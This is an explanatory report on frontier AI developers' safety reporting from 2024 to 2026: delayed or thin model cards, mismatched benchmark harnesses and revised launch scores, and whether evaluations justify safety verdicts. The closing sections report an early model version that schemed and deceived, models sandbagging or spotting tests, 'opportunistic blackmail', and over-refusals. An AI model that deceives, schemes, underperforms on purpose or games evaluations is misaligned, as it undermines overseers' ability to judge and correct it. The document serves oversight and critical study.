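OpenAI also released a product before publishing its safety report: Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes up what it finds, in February 2025. It claimed to have done "rigorous safety testing" but published the report 22 days after the release, by TIME's count, the same delay as for Google's first card. OpenAI gave the publication Transformer some information about its tests when asked.

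Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short and thin as Google's first card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Kahn and Nolan, and safety researchers criticised it too. (Llama 4 is better known for a separate dispute over the version Meta entered on a public leaderboard.)

Also in April, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying the model was "not a frontier model". It did publish one for its reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, which beat GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

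xAI went further than any of them with Grok 4, which it launched in July 2025 without a card. A few days earlier, its chatbot had posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". Boaz Barak of OpenAI and Samuel Marks of Anthropic both criticised xAI in public for ignoring basic safety practices, as KnowTechie's *Top AI researchers warn against xAI’s ‘reckless’ safety culture* recounts. Both men work for competitors, and OpenAI had published late itself, but anyone could check the fact they were complaining about. xAI said that it had tested for dangerous capabilities, without releasing the results. At the end of August TIME reported that there was still no safety report. xAI was not among the seven companies that made the White House commitments, but it had signed the ones in Seoul.

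### "Experimental", "preview" and "not a frontier model"

In several of these cases, the developer's view of whether it owed a report depended on what it called the model. Google cited "experimental" status to explain why there was no card, and "preview" status to explain why there was only a short one. OpenAI said it would never publish a card because its model was "not a frontier model."

Google's terms have no basis in the promises. The White House commitments refer to "public releases" and the Seoul ones to "deploying" a model, and neither makes an exception for previews. The signatories of the August letter argued that a system anyone on the internet can use "has been deployed in every meaningful sense". An experimental release to, say, 500 invited testers who know what they are getting might deserve different treatment, but Google released the model to every free user of Gemini.

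Google's documents suggest that the label indicated little about the model. The card it published in April was for "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". In a footnote to the May edition, Google said it would now call the model in that card "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". So the same March model had appeared under both names, and Google's stated reason for the missing documents had changed with the name.

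OpenAI's label has a much better basis, since the White House commitments exempt models that are not at the frontier. The label was also accurate. Google's May card includes a table of developers' own scores, in which GPT-4.1 scored 66.3% on a set of graduate-level science questions and o3 scored 83.3%. On a set of software-repair tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6% and o3 scored 69.1%.

GPT-4.1 could still have posed new risks, though readers might infer otherwise from the phrase "not a frontier model." OpenAI was advertising it as more capable than GPT-4o, an older model whose tests had shown some risks, though below the level at which OpenAI would have held it back. Kahn and Nolan pointed out that without a report, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether GPT-4.1 had crossed that level. OpenAI could answer that if o3 is stronger and is safe enough to release, a weaker model should be too. That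 argument is fairly convincing about raw ability, but it doesn't cover safeguards. A weaker model may be more useful to a criminal than a stronger one if it refuses fewer requests.

The exemption also depends on what competitors have released by then. In March Google could plausibly claim to have the best model in the world. By 9 May its own table showed the newest version of Gemini 2.5 Pro behind o3 on six of the seven benchmarks that had scores for both. The White House wording probably didn't cover that version as a separate release, even though it belonged to the same family and the March version had just set off a cyber alert.

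### Does a missing report mislead anyone?

Releasing the model without its safety report on 25 March probably misled few people. Google made no claim about safety in its announcement, most chatbot users have never heard of model cards, and those who had heard of them noticed within days that one was missing. People lacked information, but they didn't believe anything false. It is fairer to criticize Google for publishing the report late, or for breaking its promises if they are read in the ordinary way.

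Google's statements in place of the missing report are better candidates for being accurate but misleading. On 2 April, its spokesperson mentioned development evaluations and assurance evaluations. Since critics were asking about dangerous capabilities, a reader would probably assume these evaluations covered them. But Google's April card lists the tests under its safety framework, which cover weapons and hacking, as a separate category. The spokesperson's word "including" left room for those tests, so the statement wasn't false, but it didn't confirm that Google had run them.

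More troublingly, Google wrote in the first card that the model's "main safety limitations" were "over-refusals and tone", meaning that it sometimes declined harmless requests and could sound preachy. Anyone who stopped there would think these were Gemini 2.5 Pro's most serious safety problems. Google published the results on hacking and weapons twelve days later.

Google could say that it uses "safety limitations" for everyday behaviour and deals with dangerous capabilities separately. To its credit, it had also announced on the card's first page that a report on those capabilities was coming. Still, the sentence about over-refusals and tone was still in the May edition, a page before the section that reports the cyber alert. Without any card, readers would have known that they lacked this information, but the short card gave them a reassuring answer.

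OpenAI gave little detail about its "rigorous safety testing," and xAI gave little about its unpublished evaluations. Both companies may have done everything they claimed, but readers can't tell how thorough the tests were until the companies publish their reports.

### Reporting since 2025

TIME noted that OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-5 on the day the model launched in August 2025, and contrasted that release with Deep Research. Anthropic has continued to publish long system cards for its main models in 2026.

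Google has given at least one specialised version of Gemini 2.5 its own model card, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, dated 1 August 2025. This partly addresses Bankston's worry about variants. Google has also kept revising the rules behind its tests. Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework* lists four versions, the latest from April 2026.

Bankston and Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, concluded from the Gemini dispute that lawmakers should make reporting compulsory. Peter Kyle said during Britain's 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. He became technology minister, but by February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

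## Do the published scores describe the released model and compare like with like?

Readers tend to assume that published scores belong to the released model, and that scores printed side by side came from the same test under the same conditions. Either assumption can be wrong even if every number is correct, so a developer that publishes its test results on launch day can still mislead people about what it tested.

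Published scores may not describe the released model, because developers may test a copy saved during training, called a checkpoint, while they continue to improve the model. This caused trouble for OpenAI in December 2024, when its newest model appeared to be worse than the preview.

### The o1 card and the checkpoints behind it

On 5 December 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. In the system card, OpenAI (2024) compared the finished model with an earlier version, o1-preview, and o1 did worse on some tests. It avoided unsafe answers to 92% of a difficult set of harmful requests, compared with 93.4% for o1-preview. It also refused slightly more harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program.

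Dylan Patel, an industry analyst, wrote that by OpenAI's own benchmarks, o1 was "worse than the o1 preview in many ways". An OpenAI employee who posts under the name Roon replied that OpenAI had not run some of the benchmarks on the version it released. Roon said the results of the dangerous-capability tests came from an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and was "not entirely sure" why OpenAI hadn't communicated this better.

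Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, collected these exchanges in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. He learned about the checkpoint after drafting his review and had to rewrite it. He complained that OpenAI had tested a substantially weaker model, labelled the results "o1" and published them alongside the real o1. He concluded that, apart from the reports by outside testers, o1 had no proper system card "at all".

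He was right that the card gave the wrong impression. OpenAI cautioned that exact numbers for the model in production "may vary slightly", but most readers would take that to mean small differences in either direction. Patel thought the scores described the released o1, and so did Mowshowitz at first. An employee corrected this in posts after the launch.

But "at all" probably goes too far, since Roon had said only that some results came from an earlier version. An unofficial copy of the card's *Scope of testing* section contains extra lines, apparently from a later edition, that list two checkpoints behind the o1 results, one "near-final" and one released on 5 December. According to these lines, the later improvements were incremental, mainly in following instructions and formats, and OpenAI had decided that its earlier frontier testing still applied. So part of the card probably described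 the released model, though readers of the original edition couldn't tell which part.

Better instruction-following can also greatly affect results on tests of dangerous abilities. Many of these tests require a model to operate software tools, and a model that uses a tool wrongly can fail a task it could otherwise do. METR, one of the outside testers, estimated that about 70% of the failures it observed in o1 were likely spurious, including failures to use its tools correctly. Mowshowitz assumed that METR had tested the final version. An earlier checkpoint that followed instructions less well may have failed for such reasons more often.

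Using the weaker checkpoint understated o1's abilities, which made it look worse to customers and safer to people worried about hacking or weapons. OpenAI rated o1 a low risk for hacking and for acting autonomously, and by Roon's account the tests behind those ratings used the earlier checkpoint. As Mowshowitz presents it, Roon defended this by saying that the tests are meant to certify that a model isn't dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But that purpose makes the choice of checkpoint matter more, because a stronger version might succeed at a dangerous task that a weaker one failed.

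OpenAI also used the name o1 loosely elsewhere in the card. To see how often the model knowingly deceived users, OpenAI had another model read about 100,000 answers and the reasoning behind them. It wrote that the answers came from o1-preview, but in the next paragraph reported that 0.17% "of o1's responses" looked deceptive. A careful reader could spot the switch, but someone who quoted only the percentage would probably attribute it to o1 instead of o1-preview.

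Mowshowitz asked OpenAI on 11 December which parts of the card described the released model, and two days later he had received no substantive answer. OpenAI was much clearer about its next small reasoning model. The *o3-mini system card* names the near-final checkpoint and the launched one, and explains in a few sentences that the near-final checkpoint supplied only the results of red teaming, in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, and of two persuasion tests involving people.

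### Was the tested Llama 4 better than the public one?

Meta faced the opposite accusation in 2025. According to press reports, it had boosted Llama 4's scores by publishing results from an internal version instead of the released one. Meta denied this, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, as Forlini (2026) recounts in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*.

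Parts of o1's system card described a weaker model than the one people used, whereas Llama 4's users, if the reports were right, got a worse model than its scores suggested. Those scores could still have been true of some version of Llama 4, but customers can't sensibly choose a product by the results of a version they can't get.

LeCun's word "fudged" also suggests that somebody at Meta knew the results were misleading, while the other disputes over scores leave intent open. But it is one word from a former executive, and it doesn't establish who decided what.

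### One model, two scores

Even when a developer tests the released model, the score depends partly on the harness, the software that gives the model its questions and determines which tools it can use and how much of its earlier work it can see. ARC Prize, a nonprofit that runs a series of reasoning tests, has warned that self-reported scores can't be compared like for like because the prompts, choice of questions and other details vary.

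The biggest dispute about a harness concerned GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 3 September 2026. One of its headline results came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games made by ARC Prize. The games have no instructions, so the player must work out the goal and rules by trial and error. A model's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people.

On launch day, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with what ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter harness.

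The two harnesses differ mainly in what they let the model remember. The Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. After each move, the model can reread its past moves and short notes, but it loses the rest of its reasoning and has to work out its plan again. OpenAI had complained about this in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), adding that the official harness also discarded the oldest part of a game's record once the record passed 175,000 characters.

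With the Provider Adapter, the model keeps its private reasoning from one move to the next. When the record gets too long, the system condenses it instead of cutting off the beginning, a process called compaction. ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
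|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |

Raising the reasoning effort helped Astra a great deal when it had to work out each game again after every move. It made almost no difference when the adapter preserved Astra's reasoning between moves. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter even with the reasoning effort set to none. The adapter runs also cost less, so extra computing alone does not explain the better score.

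### 99.9% against 7.8%

OpenAI claimed in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". A table further down compared this score with 7.8% for Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. But Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter, while the other two came from ARC Prize's standard setup. Google made a similarly mismatched comparison in 2023, between 32 attempts by Gemini and a single answer from GPT-4.

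In a footnote to Astra's score, OpenAI said that Astra had used OpenAI's own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance", and that the changes did not specifically target ARC-AGI-3. The footnote doesn't mention that Sol had run without those settings, or how much they affect the score. Neither the text nor the table includes the 62.7%.

Many readers thought the scores were directly comparable. The comparison of 99.9% with 7.8% spread widely, and Constantin acknowledged that her publication, The Next Web, had repeated it without mentioning the harness. If technology journalists missed the difference in harness, most customers would have too.

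The best available comparison is Astra's 62.7% against Sol's 7.8%, since both scores come from the standard harness. Astra's score is about eight times higher, so OpenAI didn't need the uneven comparison to show that Astra was much better. But the word "saturates" does depend on the adapter, because a model that scores 62.7% still has plenty of room to improve.

Even the 62.7% and 7.8% scores may not be perfectly comparable. ARC Prize's testing policy caps spending at $10,000 per run, and every Astra run in the table cost more than that. If the cap applied to Sol, Astra had a larger budget than Sol.

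The two models are harder to compare with memory preserved. In July OpenAI had run Sol with the same two settings, and Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. But those runs used the public games, while Astra's official scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps hidden. ARC Prize expects models to do better on the hidden games, but Sol did worse on them with the official harness, scoring 7.8%. So there is no reliable way to convert Sol's 38.3% into a score comparable to Astra's 99.9%.

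Press coverage in July had already made a similar mistake in Sol's favour. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* said Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% that Opus 5 had scored with the official harness, although the two models were tested under different conditions.

### Is it fair to use the developer's own harness?

OpenAI has a good case for reporting the 99.9%. It trains its models to keep their reasoning, and they also do so in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. A harness that discards the reasoning tests the models under a handicap that most users never impose. OpenAI wrote that it had reviewed Sol's failed games and found that much of the confusion came from the harness, not the model. It also recommends the same settings to outside developers, so the setup was not exclusive to OpenAI.

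François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted this argument. He ruled out harnesses built to solve the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but accepted general settings available to every API customer. He said that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but he considered this acceptable as long as the company clearly reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder read this as a concession that ARC Prize's test had put Sol at a disadvantage.

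Companies tune their own harnesses to their models, so the plain Standard harness, which treats all models alike, gives a better idea of which model is more capable by itself. ARC Prize writes in its policy that the two harnesses "answer different evaluation questions", and it reports their scores separately. A company choosing a product for long tasks should probably care more about the adapter score, while a researcher comparing models from rival companies should start with the Standard score.

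Some of the criticism was therefore too harsh. The headline of Constantin's article credits the harness, not the model, with the 99.9%, but Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games with the same two settings. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported warnings that Astra's record scores relied on "heavy prompt optimization", but the disputed settings on ARC-AGI-3 controlled the model's memory, not the wording of its prompts.

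The 7.8% was the unfair part of the comparison. Five weeks before the launch, OpenAI had published an article arguing that this score badly understated what Sol could do, and explaining why. It then used the same score for Sol in a table where Astra had the better settings. OpenAI knew that the settings made a large difference, though this doesn't prove that anyone meant to mislead. It could have printed 62.7% beside the 99.9%, as ARC Prize did, or added a sentence to the footnote.

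OpenAI's launch post also quoted Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had surpassed the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels, "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". This result, too, depended on OpenAI's adapter and came from a run at maximum effort, as Buntz (2026) explains in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. ARC Prize published the lower score the same day. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested at the launch that Astra might be an artificial general intelligence, but ARC Prize said that it was not claiming this.

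### The numbers that changed on launch day

OpenAI also changed five metrics in the launch post after first publishing it. The post appeared shortly after 2 p.m. New York time on 3 September. OpenAI soon took it down and restored it that afternoon with the changed metrics. The company first blamed the removal on a bug, then on an internet outage. It later said that it couldn't disclose the reason, but that the reason had nothing to do with the benchmarks.

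Forlini pieced the changes together from archived copies. Some had already reversed by the time she wrote about them the next day, and a later copy of the post shows further reversals:

| Test | Model | First version | Changed to | Later copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination benchmark (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, hard mathematics | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
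| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83% |
| ExploitBench (June–August 2026), new software flaws | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| HealthBench Professional, medical questions | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, coding | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |

Not all the changes helped Astra. Its lead in mathematics grew for a while because its rivals' scores fell, but its lead over Sol on the ExploitBench test shrank, and two Anthropic models gained on the medical questions. Forlini's headline, that OpenAI "quietly boosts some" of Astra's metrics, is accurate but covers only some of the changes, as she makes clear in the article.

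An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points", depending on the checkpoint, the harness and the run. The spokesperson said OpenAI had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of how the available models perform. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at the AI company Snorkel AI, wasn't surprised by the revised scores, because all these details are typically still changing in the days before a launch. He wanted companies that revise a score to report what changed in the test.

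Fable 5.1's mathematics score fell by almost ten points and then recovered, which noise of a few points doesn't easily explain. The published scores on this test look like fractions of about 41 problems, in which case the swing was four problems. OpenAI also published two different scores on the same test for Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, with 87.8% in the English launch post and 90.2% in a Spanish copy.

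OpenAI has contradicted itself about which of Sol's two ExploitBench scores, 5.5% or 11.5%, is closer to what customers get. It told Forlini that it was considering a return to 5.5% because the 11.5% reflected a level of reasoning that customers couldn't buy. But in a footnote to the launch post, it called the 5.5% "an artifact" of a turn limit that real customers using maximum effort wouldn't face. The choice of score changes the comparison with Astra, whose 39% is about seven times 5.5% but less than three and a half times 11.5%.

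Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* had already reported OpenAI's early figures for Astra, 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 and 57.7% on Terminal-Bench. The ARC-AGI-3 figure later rose to 99.9%, probably because OpenAI replaced the score from the highest effort setting with the highest score from any setting. In ARC Prize's results, 98.6% is Astra's adapter score at maximum effort, and 99.9% is its score one setting below "extra high".

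### The best score at any effort

A note under OpenAI's tables reads, "Evaluation scores are the maximum at any effort." This means that for each test, OpenAI reports the score from whichever level of reasoning effort worked best. OpenAI disclosed this practice, and it is reasonable if customers can choose the level too. But customers who leave the setting alone shouldn't expect to match every score, and the tables don't show which setting produced each one.

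Taking the maximum also inflates a score slightly when measurements are noisy. Suppose a model's true score is 60% at each of five effort levels, and random error typically moves each measurement by about two points. The highest of the five will average roughly 62%. A rival's score from a single run is not inflated in this way. OpenAI usually takes the scores of other companies' models from published leaderboards, according to Forlini, so the number of settings behind each score may vary.

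Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, researchers at Stanford, suspected that the revisions were more than ordinary corrections. They told Forlini that a company can quickly rerun its tests under different conditions, "and it's better for their marketing". Critics call this "benchmaxxing". The slight rise in Astra's coding score could reflect either benchmaxxing or an honest correction, and nobody outside OpenAI has shown which.

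If OpenAI is right about the noise, many of the leads in its launch post mean very little. OpenAI called Astra "the best model for software engineering to date". On DeepSWE, a coding test in the post, Astra scored 74.1%, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 73.8% and Claude Opus 5 73.7%. On FrontierCode Main, another coding test, Astra was 0.2 points behind Claude Fable 5, even though OpenAI had given Astra an extra instruction about writing clean code. OpenAI said it hadn't optimised this instruction for the test. On Terminal-Bench, Astra had a clearer lead over Anthropic's older models but was only about two points ahead of Fable 5.1.

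The footnotes list other differences in test conditions. On two tests, the scores listed for Fable belong to Mythos, which is the same model with fewer safeguards. On a hacking test, OpenAI removed the six-hour time limit for Astra and Sol, though it said this made little difference. OpenAI deserves credit for disclosing these differences, some of which help its competitors. A reader would still have to check more than a dozen notes to know which rows compare like with like.

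### What does a 4.2% hallucination rate measure?

Reuel and Hardy's more specific complaint was about the hallucination benchmark, whose result had halved and then doubled again. The system card contains "barely any details about the evaluation", they said, and doesn't give the number of test items. Without that number, nobody can judge how much of the change from 4.2% to 2% could be chance. The change would be about one answer on a test of 50 items, or about 110 answers on a test of 5,000. The section on hallucinations in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is about a page long.

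The benchmark's name may also have misled people about what it measures. OpenAI's launch post describes a "capability-hallucination evaluation", which tests whether a model makes misleading claims about what it can do. According to the post, Astra was three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its capabilities in one evaluation, which matches the drop from 12.2% to 4.2%. If this is the same benchmark, the 4.2% covers only one narrow kind of false statement. Because "hallucination" usually refers to any invented fact, the figure sounds as if Astra makes things up in about one answer in 24.

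Live Science reported the 4.2% simply as Astra's hallucination rate on internal tests. Alongside it, the article reported that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had found a rate of 51% for Astra at maximum effort, down from 92% for Sol. Both tests showed a large improvement, but they can't both be measuring how often an ordinary user will get a made-up answer, and OpenAI doesn't explain in its table what its percentage counts.

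## Do the reported tests support the conclusion that a model is safe enough?

A score can describe the released model and come from a fair comparison without showing that the model is safe. To conclude that it is safe, a developer also needs an argument about what the score means. In 2025, critics complained that system cards often left out most of that argument.

### How a test can rule out a dangerous ability

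When a developer concludes from a test that its model can't give serious help with, say, a biological weapon, it relies on three claims:

1. Any model with the dangerous ability would score above a certain level on the test.
2. This model scored below that level.
3. The testers got about as much out of the model as a determined user could.

The third claim is about elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. They might give it the right software tools, allow it several attempts, or use a version that doesn't refuse dangerous questions.

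Suppose a card reports that a model scored 45% on a test of rescuing failed virology experiments. If the developer doesn't say what a dangerous model would score, readers can't interpret the number. It would be alarming if experts averaged 30%, but reassuring if nobody could help with a weapon without scoring 90%. If the developer had set the danger level at 40%, a score of 45% would mean the test couldn't rule out that the model can help make a weapon. It wouldn't prove that the model can, since making a weapon may be much harder than the test. If the testers marked correct answers wrong because of their formatting, users might get far more out of the model than 45% suggests.

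Even good elicitation shows only what testers have managed to get a model to do so far. Samadi (2026) points out in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* that OpenAI's safety framework treats a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on the model's capabilities, because people may later find better techniques.

### What the 2025 reports left unexplained

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs a website about AI companies' safety practices, reviewed reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) concluded that the companies usually didn't explain why their results, which often looked strong, indicated safety.

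OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for its reasoning model o3. It acknowledged that the first was nearing saturation, meaning that models score too close to the top to be distinguished. On the other three, o3 matched or beat human experts. OpenAI nevertheless judged its models to be only "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and didn't say what result would have changed that assessment. It also wrote that its models couldn't "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, hacking exercises in which the player breaks into a system to find hidden text. But it didn't define sufficient success, and its Deep Research tool had solved 70% of these challenges.

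Google DeepMind wrote that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" get people through the main bottlenecks in making a weapon. To support this, it published only the results of six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Readers couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, though Google didn't state its thresholds for those tests either.

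Anthropic treated Claude Opus 4 as possibly dangerous in biology and gave it stronger safeguards, but decided that the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 didn't need them. It listed thresholds for many of its tests, mostly without explaining what they meant or which ones its decision depended on. Stein-Perlman called two of the thresholds "absurd". Anthropic also repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but this is weak evidence of safety because a less capable model could still be dangerous.

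Anthropic singled out two groups of network challenges as its main indicators of catastrophic risk from hacking. Opus 4 solved two of the four challenges in the first group, while an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had solved none. The second group had three simulated networks, two of which Sonnet 3.7 had already passed. Anthropic gave no score for Opus 4 on this group and said only that it did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on all three networks.

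None of this shows that any of the models was dangerous. OpenAI's biology results are the most troubling example, since beating experts seems worrying. Anthropic had also supplied part of the missing argument for a different set of challenges, on exploiting software flaws. It wrote that a model without those skills would be unlikely to help an expert attacker, so failing the challenges would count as evidence of safety. Stein-Perlman quoted this passage in a footnote, but thought Anthropic had given it less prominence.

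No one in the discussion under the article claimed to speak for a company, but one commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require a model to remember things for long or learn on the job, so a model can score very well and still be of little use to a real attacker. That may be right, but a developer that believes it should say so, because readers who see pages of scores followed by a verdict will assume that the verdict was based on the scores.

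### How much can weak elicitation hide?

Stein-Perlman also accused the companies of underestimating their models by testing them badly. On part of a set of AI research tasks called RE-Bench, Anthropic scored Sonnet 3.7 at 0.24 and its predecessor, known as Sonnet 3.6, at 0.21. METR had earlier scored Sonnet 3.6 at 0.51 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic did warn that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's, so part of the difference between the testers may come from something other than elicitation.

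Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman still doesn't think the model was dangerous. If that's right, Meta reached a true conclusion from tests that couldn't support it.

Scores also depend heavily on how many attempts a model gets. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, counting one attempt at each task, but the score was about 0.72 when it recalculated to allow for several attempts. Extra attempts can make this much difference because a model that succeeds at a task one time in ten has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Anthropic once planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries, reasoning that developers could probably raise a 10% success rate easily.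 It later gave models one attempt, as OpenAI did.

The fairer way to count successes over repeated attempts depends on the danger. A hacker can run ten versions of a program and keep the one that works, but someone following laboratory instructions may not be able to tell which of ten answers is right.

Stein-Perlman says these examples are cherry-picked because companies disclose too little about their elicitation for a systematic check. The examples show that weak elicitation can hide most of a model's ability on a particular test, but they provide less support for his broader claim that reported abilities are generally substantially below true abilities.

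### Could a deceptive model have produced the same card?

Even a well-run test can give the wrong result if the model detects that it is being tested. The model might deliberately do badly at dangerous tasks, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave well only while it is being watched.

In May 2025 the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist criticized the Claude Opus 4 card, particularly its section on alignment, which covers whether the model behaves as its makers intend. Nostalgebraist suggested that Anthropic would have observed much the same things and published much the same card even if the model had been deceptive and badly aligned.

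Several details in the card prompted the question. Anthropic had run the same tests on successive versions during training and used the results to guide further training, so it seemed bound to end up with a version that passed. Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found that an early version often schemed and deceived, and advised against deploying it, but didn't test the version that Anthropic released. Opus 4 could also tell, at least sometimes, that it was being tested. Anthropic had measured how often this happened in only one group of tests, by counting the times the model said so.

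Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 10% of models like this one are unsafe, and that a safe model has a 90% chance of producing such a reassuring card and an unsafe one an 80% chance. Out of 1,000 models, 810 of the 900 safe ones and 80 of the 100 unsafe ones would get the card. About 9% of the models with reassuring cards would then be unsafe, so reading Anthropic's 120 pages should barely change a reader's initial estimate of 10%. If only 10% of unsafe models got such a card, the figure would fall to about 1.2%. The card's value as evidence depends on how differently safe and unsafe models would do on the tests, and a longer card doesn't necessarily increase that difference.

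The real probabilities are unknown. nostalgebraist strongly doubted that Opus 4 was secretly deceptive, but mainly from using the model and from some trust that Anthropic had seen reassuring evidence it hadn't published.

Anthropic employees who had worked on the assessment replied at length, saying they had never meant it as proof that the model was safe. One wrote that it was reasonable for a reader to be nervous after reading it. The card partly supports their account, since it says Anthropic found "concerning behavior in Claude Opus 4 along many dimensions" (quoted in Belshaw, *The phrase 'opportunistic blackmail' is not one you want to read*).

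The employees also disputed the suggestion that Anthropic had simply trained until the tests came out well. Most of the work was searching for situations that would make the model misbehave, and they had left some bad behaviour without a targeted fix because they didn't understand its cause. They had also examined earlier versions and similar models, and thought that a deceptive model would probably have slipped up at some stage. That is a good reason to put the chance of an unsafe model getting through below the 80% in the example. They conceded that their methods wouldn't be enough for a future model that could hide its intentions well.

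According to one employee, the case for releasing Opus 4 rested mainly on its lack of dangerous abilities, together with its safeguards against misuse, so readers should look to the chapter on dangerous abilities. That advice was sensible, but Stein-Perlman's complaint was about the tests in that chapter. A deceptive model could also fail an ability test on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. The employee suggested training a model directly on tasks like those in the test. If it still failed, a hidden ability would be much less likely.

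### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Anthropic's safety framework set a threshold for AI research called AI R&D-4, which a model would reach if it could do the whole job of a junior, remote-only Anthropic researcher. In the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic wrote that the model's scores on one set of tests had roughly reached the level below which the company could easily rule this out. So it relied instead on impressions of how the model handled long, complex tasks and on a survey of its own staff.

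Anthropic reported that none of the 16 participants believed that better tools could turn the model into a substitute for such a researcher within three months. At first, eleven had thought it unlikely, three had thought it likely, and two had thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic contacted the last five and wrote that they had either had a different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It had a reason to ask, since several had given answers that seemed to conflict, such as doubting that the model could manage a week-long task even with human help. But Anthropic checked only the answers of these five, so the follow-up could only lower the number of participants who thought the model could replace such a researcher now or within three months.

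Mowshowitz quoted these passages from the card in *Claude Opus 4.6* and wondered whether the five had in effect been reminded how important it was not to say yes. He also thought the survey asked the wrong question, because "unlikely" meant a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had put the chance at 30%, Anthropic could still have reported that none believed it. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the decision "crazy" and contrary to the spirit of Anthropic's original policy. Mowshowitz agreed that it went against the policy's spirit, but he thought the release was correct and wrote that every other company's system was worse.

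Anthropic used the survey again that month in a risk report that rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research "very low". METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support the conclusion. It also found that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no. So the statement that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold was inaccurate as well as misleading. Anthropic knew only that 15 people had ended up below 50%.

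Anthropic showed METR the survey questions, which it hadn't published. The survey's title mentioned the safety level at stake, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) argued that this wording might nudge people towards low estimates. METR also doubted, based on its own experiments with programmers, that people can judge well how much AI affects their work. The Opus 4.6 staff's estimates of their own productivity gains ranged from 30% to 700%.

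METR's most basic objection was to the threshold. Research could speed up enormously if AI systems ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, but even a perfect survey about replacing researchers would miss this if no single researcher was fully replaceable.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on the months in which the public had used Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a risky field of science. (Anthropic had the right to veto the review, a right METR hopes to narrow in future, but asked for no redactions.)

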